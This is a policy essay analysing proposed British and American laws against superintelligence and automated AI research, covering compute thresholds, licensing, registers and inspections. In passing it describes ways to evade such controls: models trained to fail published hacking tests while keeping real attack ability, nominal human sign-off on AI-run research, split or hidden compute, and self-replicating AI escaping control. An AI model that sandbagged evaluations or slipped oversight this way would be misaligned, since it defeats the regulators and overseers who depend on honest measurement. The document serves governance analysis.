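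A developer could therefore be reckless without noticing the risk. English law once took a similar approach to criminal damage, but in 2003 the House of Lords went back to requiring that defendants be aware of the risk. The case concerned two boys, aged 11 and 12, who lit newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage without realising the fire might spread. ControlAI's standard is fairer than the one the judges abandoned because it takes account of what the particular developer knows, but it is still unusually strict for a crime that carries a life sentence.

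Suppose a small British company trains a model to find and fix bugs in accounting software. Programming is not one of the four skills, but a model that learns to recognise faulty code may also learn to exploit it. Before the training, the model could break into 4 of 50 test servers without help, and afterwards it can break into 12.

The company has not committed the intentional offence, because it did not design the training to improve hacking. Clause 13 defines an improvement as material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase, and an expert could well consider a threefold rise meaningful. That definition applies only within clause 13, but a court would probably also use it for clauses 7 and 8, which leave "material" undefined. If the improvement is material, the court must presume a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence, even though breaking into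 12 servers is nowhere near overpowering the state.

This presumption settles only the first part of the offence. The company should be safe if it filtered hacking material out of its training data, avoided rewarding break-ins and watched for side effects of the kind it found. If it broke the precaution rules in a way connected with the risk, the breach alone would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The breach would also be a separate offence punishable only by a fine, so prosecutors would have wide discretion over whether a careless engineer faced a fine or a possible life sentence.

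A company might also avoid testing for hacking, since a bad result could be used against it. To counter this, the draft would have courts consider whether a developer ignored warnings. It also requires a scheme to protect developers who took the prescribed measures and report an accidental result. But the offences would take effect three months after Royal Assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme.

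The American bill's penalties also apply to reckless violations, according to Reason. American courts usually call people reckless only if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Under that definition, the accounting company might escape conviction if it had no idea that its model could hack. A frontier developer that had tested its model for hacking and published the results could not claim ignorance.

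### The objection to defining a ban by its outcome

Katalina, a lawyer who writes on AI safety, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that a ban on AI that could cause human extinction would apply only after the harm, with nobody left to enforce it. The two bills avoid the simplest form of this mistake because they cover what a system *can* do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a catastrophe. The objection still applies to proving what a system can do, since nobody can safely demonstrate a capability to overpower a state or disempower humanity.

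The blogger TsviBT asked, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, how much of a problem vague definitions are. Courts deal with them all the time. Katalina replies that society survives when a court mistakes manslaughter for murder, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals avoid tax while staying just inside the law. Katalina thinks such companies get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent, and that a ban on superintelligence that worked so badly would be unacceptable.

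Katalina would instead ban precursors to superintelligence, defined by exact thresholds, and hold developers liable even if they meant no harm. The suggested models are nuclear rules that set figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The nuclear comparison supports exact definitions less than it seems to. The 8 kilograms is the amount of plutonium whose disappearance international inspectors must be able to detect, not a legal limit, and Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement among suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. A law that combines a broad prohibition with technical figures set by specialists therefore follows the nuclear example fairly closely,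 and ControlAI's draft does this by leaving the details to regulations. The main difference is that inspectors can weigh plutonium, while there is no accepted unit for measuring hacking or deception.

Exact rules are also easy to evade when they describe the wrong thing. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited semi-automatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two features from a list that included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling very similar rifles. An AI developer could evade a rule based on a hacking test in the same way, by training its model to fail the published exercises without making it much worse at real attacks. Under ControlAI's draft, official test results count as evidence but are not conclusive. This makes the rule harder to evade but leaves an honest developer less sure what it forbids.

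According to the Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers complaints about vagueness by saying that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. The first point is right. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance capable of affecting the mind, with some exemptions, because chemists kept inventing drugs that were not on the banned list. But experts can test a drug safely in a laboratory. Yampolskiy's second point supports Katalina, because if proof comes too late, a ban would have to rely on precursors instead of proof of superintelligence.

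Katalina's demand for liability without intent is harder to accept. A law can reasonably fine a company for skipping a compulsory test even if the company meant no harm, and ControlAI's draft already includes such a fine. But imprisoning an engineer for life for an improvement that nobody intended or could have foreseen would be unjust, and it would discourage the testing that the rest of the law depends on.

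### Whether the ban binds the government

Armed forces and intelligence services have reasons to want powerful AI, so a ban that covered only companies might move the work into government laboratories. British statutes normally bind the Crown only if they do so expressly or by clear implication. Clauses 11 and 16 of ControlAI's draft expressly apply both the ban on superintelligence and the precursor rules to the Crown.

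The part of the draft that deals with inspections, suspension notices and penalties has no such clause. The Ministry of Defence would therefore have to obey the ban, but could argue that inspectors had no power to enter its laboratories. The Home Secretary, who would authorise the inspections, is also responsible for MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and so might have to investigate it. An independent inspectorate that reported to Parliament would be more credible.

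The precursor rules would also cause problems for the AI Security Institute. Testers sometimes give a model extra training to find out how dangerous it could become in an attacker's hands. Testers who deliberately improved a model's hacking this way could commit the main offence, because the draft doesn't exempt safety research. A narrow exemption for supervised tests on isolated computers would solve this, though other agencies would no doubt try to use it too.

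Sanders and Casar's summary forbids any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence and does not mention federal agencies. The US Supreme Court normally presumes that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. In 2019 it applied that presumption to the Postal Service, which had tried to challenge a company's patent under a procedure open to any "person". "Entity" might cover the Pentagon, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming federal agencies and their contractors in the prohibition.

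## Whether recursive self-improvement can be banned on its own

Supporters of a halt worry more about automated AI research than about any other precursor, because it could leave too little time for every other measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. If AI research went five times as fast, AI would advance by five years' worth of today's progress while a legislature spent a year passing a licensing law. Amodei, whose own company is automating its research, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

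A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone might also be easier to pass than a long bill. In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even get Republican support, Reason reports. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had already introduced with Sanders, so its wording is the best guide to what he has in mind.

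Two other proposals also address recursive self-improvement. Khanna plans a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The bill is not narrow, since it would also license frontier models and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Republican Pat Harrigan is co-leading, would only have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. Harrigan's involvement is some evidence of Republican interest in measuring the problem, but not yet in a ban.

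### Banning an aim or banning a system

Clause 6 of ControlAI's British draft defines automated AI research as the *objective* of enabling AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. Clause 14 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities that fit this definition.

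Because the draft forbids pursuing an objective, a company could commit the crime without succeeding. A start-up that leaves its AI agents searching for better training methods overnight would be covered even if they found nothing useful. The draft also defines research broadly, including choosing hypotheses, generating training data and designing AI chips, so a chip maker would have to check how its engineers use design software.

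Like the rules on skills, clause 14 would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations. Parliament would also need to correct an error in clause 6(3). It defines "material autonomy" for the purposes of subsection (3), which is the definition itself, but the term appears in subsection (2).

The American bill instead bans any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The omission matters because a model can speed up AI research without improving itself, for example by helping engineers build a small translation program. A skinny bill that reused this wording would still be broad, since it could cover a general-purpose model that its owner used only for payroll software.

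The British approach interferes less with ordinary uses of AI, but it is harder to enforce. Inspectors can test a model's capabilities in an afternoon, but to find out who chose a company's experiments, they have to read its internal records and question its staff.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure is weak evidence of who directs the research, since an engineer can decide exactly what to build and have Claude write the code. It is also a poor measure of speed. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain.

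A more relevant figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude *led* 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate, published in Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, relies on ratings by the company's own models, which were in effect rating their own contribution.

Surveying staff is not a reliable way to measure how much AI helps them work. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still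 misjudge how much they help.

METR therefore looked at results to estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

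That guess is the most important number for a ban and the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks also use clearly specified tasks, and progress may be slower on messier work. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

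Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it with people still involved. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of its latest models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

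Both statements could be true if AI had sped up some stages while slower ones held back overall progress, or if the work had changed since the report. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop ran by itself. If Google uses "recursive self-improvement" for a process that people still supervise, a ban that didn't define the term might outlaw the way the company works now, though Google would no doubt argue in court for a narrower meaning.

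### A lab where people approve every stage

Suppose a lab's AI proposes experiments, writes all the code and runs the tests, but a researcher reads the plan before each stage and approves or changes it.

This lab would probably not break clause 14. Its AI materially influences the designs and methods, but a person has approved them in advance, so the AI lacks material autonomy even if it does nearly all the work. The approval would come too late if the researcher read the plans only after the experiments had run. The draft does not define a "material stage", which might mean a single experiment or a training run that lasts for months.

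The lab could still be guilty if it were using the supervised work to build a system that would later do research without approval, because it would already be pursuing the forbidden objective. Prosecutors might find evidence in public statements. In October 2025, for example, Altman set OpenAI the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Under the American bill, the lab would break the law by possessing a model that *could* automate the research or that greatly accelerated it, regardless of the approvals or how closely people supervised its work.

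| | ControlAI's draft, clause 14 | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code and a person approves each stage beforehand | Lawful, unless the lab is working towards research without approval | Illegal if the model could automate or greatly accelerate the research |
| AI runs a project for a month and a person reviews the results | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| A bank uses the same model only for payroll software | Lawful | Illegal if the model has that capacity |

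### Autonomy and the rubber stamp

The British line is weak because approval can become a formality. Suppose AI agents send 400 plans a week to one researcher who works 40 hours, which leaves six minutes for each plan. If the agents speed up and send 4,000, the researcher has 36 seconds for each. The researcher could sign them all, and under the wording of clause 6 a person would have approved every stage.

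Clause 5 of ControlAI's draft already has a test for this problem. Human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count in deciding whether a system has one of the four precursor skills independently. Clause 6, the ban on automated research, has no such test, and adding one would be the most useful amendment to it.

Prosecutors would still need to prove that someone approved a plan without really reviewing it, and the draft does not require developers to record approvals at all. A better law would make them log each plan, who approved it, how long that person spent reviewing it and what they changed. Inspectors could also submit deliberately flawed plans for review, much as officials test airport security with fake weapons. If the reviewers approved nine out of ten, the company could hardly claim that people were directing its research.

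A company might respond by asking for approval less often. One signature on a plan to "improve the next model's reasoning" could cover months of work in which the AI chose every method. The law would therefore have to define how detailed a plan must be, and perhaps require new approval after a certain number of experiments.

### Speed-up as a legal limit

Anthropic's safety policy already sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically accelerating progress, though crossing it is not a crime. The threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks the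 company has already crossed it.

A dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how hard a legal limit on that speedup would be to use in court. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a judge could not fairly convict someone over the difference between 1.97 and 2.

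A statute would also have to specify what must not double. Cotra points out that progress comes from growth in training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research labour must increase by even more, because researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. The assumptions are rough, but a law against "doubling the speed of research" could apply at very different times depending on which quantity it covered.

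Regulators would need confidential data to measure any of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that counting unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Formal sign-off could also distort the figures, because a company whose researchers put their names to ideas an AI had suggested could credit its progress to better staff.

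### Share of compute

A legislature could instead limit the share of a lab's compute that AI systems control. Data centres log which account starts each job, so that share looks easier to measure than speed. AI agents already control part of the compute that Google uses to develop new models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips. Its research agents run on 2,000 of them, experiments the agents designed use 30,000, and a training run based on the results uses 50,000. The agents' share is 2%, 32% or 82%, depending on what the law counts. The narrowest definition would permit a lab in which AI made every important decision, while under the broadest, a single suggestion from an AI could put a whole training run over the limit. A company could also have an employee press the start button on each job so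 that the logs showed a person in charge.

### What the ban would slow down

METR's figures can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a complete ban on AI assistance in research. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would reduce the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. Work that now takes a year would take 20 months. The larger benefit would be preventing further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

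Clause 14 would achieve much less at first, because it lets AI do most of the research as long as people approve the plans. Much of today's acceleration could lawfully continue. The clause would matter more once AI could run research unaided, because the time people need to read the plans properly would then limit the pace. The American wording could restrict the present acceleration, but only by banning models that many companies use for other work. Even if a ban on automated research were perfectly enforced, human researchers could still build a superintelligence more slowly, so a skinny bill would gain time for other laws but wouldn't replace them.

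## Whether licences and compute registers could enforce a ban

A licensing law would give prosecutors an easier case than either bill does. They would have to prove only that a developer had carried out more than, say, 10²⁵ operations without permission, not what the system could do or who directed the research behind it. Officials can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and how long they ran. But operations are a rough guide to danger, so the law would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) advises against treating a threshold as an end in itself and recommends a procedure for updating it.

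### From application to revocation

ControlAI's brief on a new regulator describes the kind of licensing that *A Narrow Path* relies on. A developer that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would apply for a training licence and submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down. The data centre would need a compute licence, because the threshold is 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or only about 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. It would have to track its hardware and check its customers' identities to keep that licence. A company that later built a product on the model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

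The developer would also need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system will not use dangerous capabilities. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. An oil engineer can calculate how long a steel wall will withstand a fire, but AI developers have no comparable calculation, and nobody knows before training what capabilities a system will have, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). A regulator that insisted on a convincing safety case before training would therefore refuse almost every application near the frontier, turning the licence into a ban. A more lenient regulator would approve runs without knowing what they would produce.

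One compromise is to approve a run in stages. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a University of Cambridge research programme, would have developers send checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) to outside evaluators and log them with the national regulator. If the regulator approved 10²⁴ operations at a time, the developer in the example would need 30 approvals. With 10,000 chips, it would reach a checkpoint about every three days, so the chips would sit idle unless the evaluators worked fast.

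In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes building the limit into the chips. A regulator would license a certain amount of training or use, after which the chips would need new permission to continue. An official could then stop a run by not renewing the permission. *A Narrow Path* instead relies on the compute provider or the developer to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader objected that both would lose money by doing so and might hesitate, and suggested giving regulators the switch and letting companies sue if regulators used it needlessly. Aguirre's proposal would also answer this objection, but chips that can enforce such limits against a determined owner do not yet exist on a useful scale.

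The American bill also divides approval into stages, but Stan's account leaves unclear whether the new department could reject the plan a company must submit before development. If it could not, the company could still train the model and use it internally. Congress could prevent this by forbidding training until the department had approved the plan.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that comprehensive licensing in the United States would almost certainly need new legislation from Congress, although the president might be able to support parts of it with the Defense Production Act, export rules and emergency economic powers.

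If a developer broke the rules, the regulator ControlAI proposes could withdraw its licence, delete its AI systems and seek criminal charges. Deletion is the least reliable of these. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a memory card. The destruction orders in both bills have the same problem. A regulator therefore needs to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes, since revoking the licence afterwards may punish the company without removing the model.

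### Counting the operations

An inspector can estimate training compute from the model itself:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's numerical settings, and tokens are short pieces of text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

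The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the parameters in use are counted. An inspector who counted all of them would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵.

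The other method requires no access to the model:

> training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, one chip performs about 10²¹ useful operations, so about 960 chips would perform 10²⁴.

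| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | What happens at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | about 10 | Scher and colleagues would start approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | about 96 | They would forbid further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | about 960 | They would forbid training of new models |
| 10²⁵ | about 9,600 | ControlAI would require a licence; the American bill would pause work |
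| 10²⁶ | about 96,000 | The largest runs reached this level by 2025 |

Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues would also restrict developers to an approved list of techniques. Their upper limit would affect many more companies than the few at the frontier. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, renting 960 for a month costs about $1.7 million, which a small start-up could afford. Training OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much compute as the upper limit.

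The figure for the largest runs comes from Belfield (2025), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers publish little about their training compute, and the largest runs of 2026 very probably exceed that figure. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. xAI put 100,000 H100 chips in a single cluster in Memphis in 2024 and roughly doubled that number in 2025. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in a month. Officials could hardly overlook a site of that size, so a ban would be easiest to enforce against the largest developers.

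Small clusters are harder to police. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because one that size would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would pass 10²² FLOP, where approval and monitoring are supposed to begin, in 18 days. In six months it could reach 10²³ FLOP, their limit for further training of an existing model. Enforcing the two lower thresholds would therefore depend on honesty, informers or intelligence work as well as on monitoring chips.

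### What a compute register would record

Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft would give the Home Office part of the data for these calculations. The Home Secretary would review the register of main providers at least once a year. Each provider would keep customer records and file regular returns showing its total capacity, the share going to each large customer and any material change since the last return.

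The draft defines compute as capacity, so a provider could record that a customer had 1,000 chips without recording for how long. The Home Office would know the speed but not the total number of operations, and could not tell a weekend experiment from a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Requiring providers to record start and end dates would fix this.

Measuring large customers by their share of a provider's capacity is also a mistake. A customer with 960 chips uses 32% of a provider that has 3,000, but less than 1% of one that has 100,000. If providers had to report only customers above 5%, the same training run would appear in the smaller provider's return but not the larger one's. A fixed number of chips would be a better threshold, provided officials added up the chips each customer rented from different providers.

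A company that trains models in its own data centre would disclose even less. The Home Secretary could register it, because the draft covers anyone who "controls" compute, but it would have no outside customers to list, so its returns might show only how many chips it had. This is a serious gap in a law about frontier AI, because several of the largest developers own much of their compute.

Around 4,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in a month. If providers filed returns every three months, the whole run could take place between two filings.

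A duty to report suspicions would partly make up for this. Every provider, registered or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it knew or suspected that someone was using its chips for an offence under the act. The Home Office would publish guidance on warning signs. British banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, and they commit a crime if they tip off the customer. The draft has no rule against tipping off, so a provider could warn a developer, who could move the model before inspectors arrived. Providers that neglected their duties would face a civil penalty of no fixed amount, and anyone who deliberately falsified or hid records could go to prison for up to two years.

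### Inspections and orders to stop

Clause 25 allows inspections without suspicion at registered providers and at developers subject to the precaution rules. Anywhere else, the Home Secretary needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is developing a superintelligence or automating AI research, or is about to. Unregistered data centres could therefore escape routine inspections, so it is important to register enough of them.

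Suppose a start-up rents 4,000 chips in Britain and lets its AI agents run the research unsupervised. The data centre's operator becomes suspicious and reports the start-up. Inspectors arrive, and the Home Secretary issues a preservation notice under clause 27 that forbids the start-up from deleting the model or its records. A suspension notice under clause 26 then orders it to stop using the chips.

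The draft lets the Home Secretary decide how long the suspension lasts and sets no maximum. An emergency direction under clause 29 expires after six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. A suspension needs the same time limit and report to Parliament, because it can be based on a belief that the company is only *likely* to break the law.

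If the start-up ignored the order, its managers would risk up to two years in prison, but the chips would keep running. The Home Secretary can suspend only a person who has broken the law or is likely to, and can give an emergency direction only to the system's developer or operator, so neither power covers an innocent data-centre owner. Officials would have to argue that the owner, once warned, was helping the start-up commit an offence. The simplest remedy would be a power to order any provider to cut off a named customer. Sobel's proposed kill switch already focuses on data centres, though only for emergencies.

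### Better algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous system took 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after a little over four years at the slower rate, or after less than 14 months at the faster one.

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but even at the slower rate, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds every year. Each cut would bring in smaller companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their international technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would expire after 30 days unless the member governments on the body's council extended it. A national law could give its regulator a similar power and require Parliament or Congress to approve any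 lasting change.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licences would provide a delay of a few years at most, because training costs will keep falling. It also warns that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few large companies. A short delay would still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate a treaty, but *A Narrow Path* aims for a 20-year halt. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would need only about 3 × 10¹⁶ after 20 years, which one H100 could perform in little more than a minute. That trend is very unlikely to last so long, but it shows why a 20-year halt cannot depend on compute thresholds alone.

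Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. ControlAI's draft forbids automated AI research but not research by people, so a team in London could lawfully publish a method that halved the cost of training. Scher and colleagues, who would restrict research by people too, think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them regularly, though a researcher could move to a country that refused to cooperate. The restriction would also be much harder to enforce if AI could do the research.

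### Reinforcement learning and inference

The formula with the factor of six works best for models that learn mainly by predicting text. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Producing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts uses about 10²⁴ operations, not counting those that adjust its parameters. If the law counted only the adjustments, a developer could leave out much of the training computation.

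Aguirre's counting rule in *Keep the Future Human* would include this work. It adds up the computation used for data preparation, training and fine-tuning, plus any that earlier AI systems used to produce the training data, unless a person has significantly changed that data. This is a sensible way to prevent evasion, but it would be laborious to audit. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, and a developer that collected it would often not know how much compute was used to produce it.

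Inference, or running a finished model, can also add capability, because many models do better when they work on a problem for longer. A training licence would not limit this. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters that officials already monitor, but such monitoring is less of a safeguard against a model that is dangerous in ordinary use. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the agreement would leave unmonitored, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the largest open models need roughly 1,000. It could therefore probably run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

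### Scattered and hidden chips

A developer could also divide a run among many sites. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s (960 chips in total) could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. The run would take longer in practice because the sites would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections, but researchers keep publishing ways to reduce that traffic.

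Scher and colleagues anticipated this and count chips that work together over a network as one cluster. The sixty sites would be illegal, but officials would still have to find them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies. Lowering the limit below 16 chips would also help, but officials would then have to monitor many more harmless owners.

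Chips already sold are another weakness, because buyers may have resold them and smuggled chips leave few records. Governments may also hide some in military data centres or build up stocks before a ban. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but a small missing share can be dangerous. If a government traced 99% of a million H100s, the remaining 10,000 could still reach the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month. A register of large providers would be a good start, but it could not show that nobody else in the country had enough chips to break the ban.

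### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could make a later halt harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could reverse each one. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need far less training compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can copy itself and survive without human help. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips, advances in distributed training, and society's dependence on AI. The remaining four, including corporate lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. On this view, another few years of technical progress would be a more permanent obstacle to a halt than political opposition.

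These are one researcher's judgements, and the paper does not estimate how likely each development is. But the reasoning about hardware is persuasive. A government that changes its mind about inspections after an accident still cannot easily recover 100,000 chips that small buyers have resold abroad.

Barnett recommends early steps that a government could take without stopping AI development:

- find existing chips, and enforce the rules against smuggling;
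- require new chips to report their location securely, and to stop working if they cannot;
- encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips;
- keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections;
- pay for research on tamper-resistant ways to tell training from inference;
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who report problems.

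A government could add independent audits, staff interviews or inspectors stationed permanently at the labs, like those at US nuclear power plants. Barnett also wants the United States and China to exchange information about data centres and internal AI capabilities.

ControlAI's draft contains a register, inspections and protection for whistleblowers, but does not provide for tracking the location of chips. A legislator who opposes a ban could support these measures on their own. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same equipment and powers as halting it, so money spent on them would not be wasted if the country later chose a milder policy.

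The recommendations are weakest against the five developments that are almost impossible to reverse. A government could know where every chip is and a company could still train a dangerous model, because none of the steps forbids it. The steps give officials better warning and the means to act on it, but someone still has to decide to stop the training.

Barnett admits that nobody can say when that decision would come too late. No test reliably shows which model could start a dangerous chain of automated research, and no one knows how many untraced chips are too many. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early. That is good advice for a register, which costs little and is easy to repeal. It justifies an expensive restriction much less well, because a deadline nobody can identify could be used to defend almost any measure at almost any time.

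## How much frontier development one country's ban would reach

A national ban stops only the developers that a country can reach. In 2026 almost all frontier developers were either American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, or their closest foreign rivals in China, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg, who charted a database of notable models up to August 2026. An American ban would reach most frontier development, and a Chinese ban would reach most of the rest. A British ban would reach little beyond part of Google DeepMind.

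### Where the computing power is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI works mainly from customs records. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker types.

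A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%. Britain shares that last 5% with Japan, India, the Gulf states and many others, so it can have a few percent at most.

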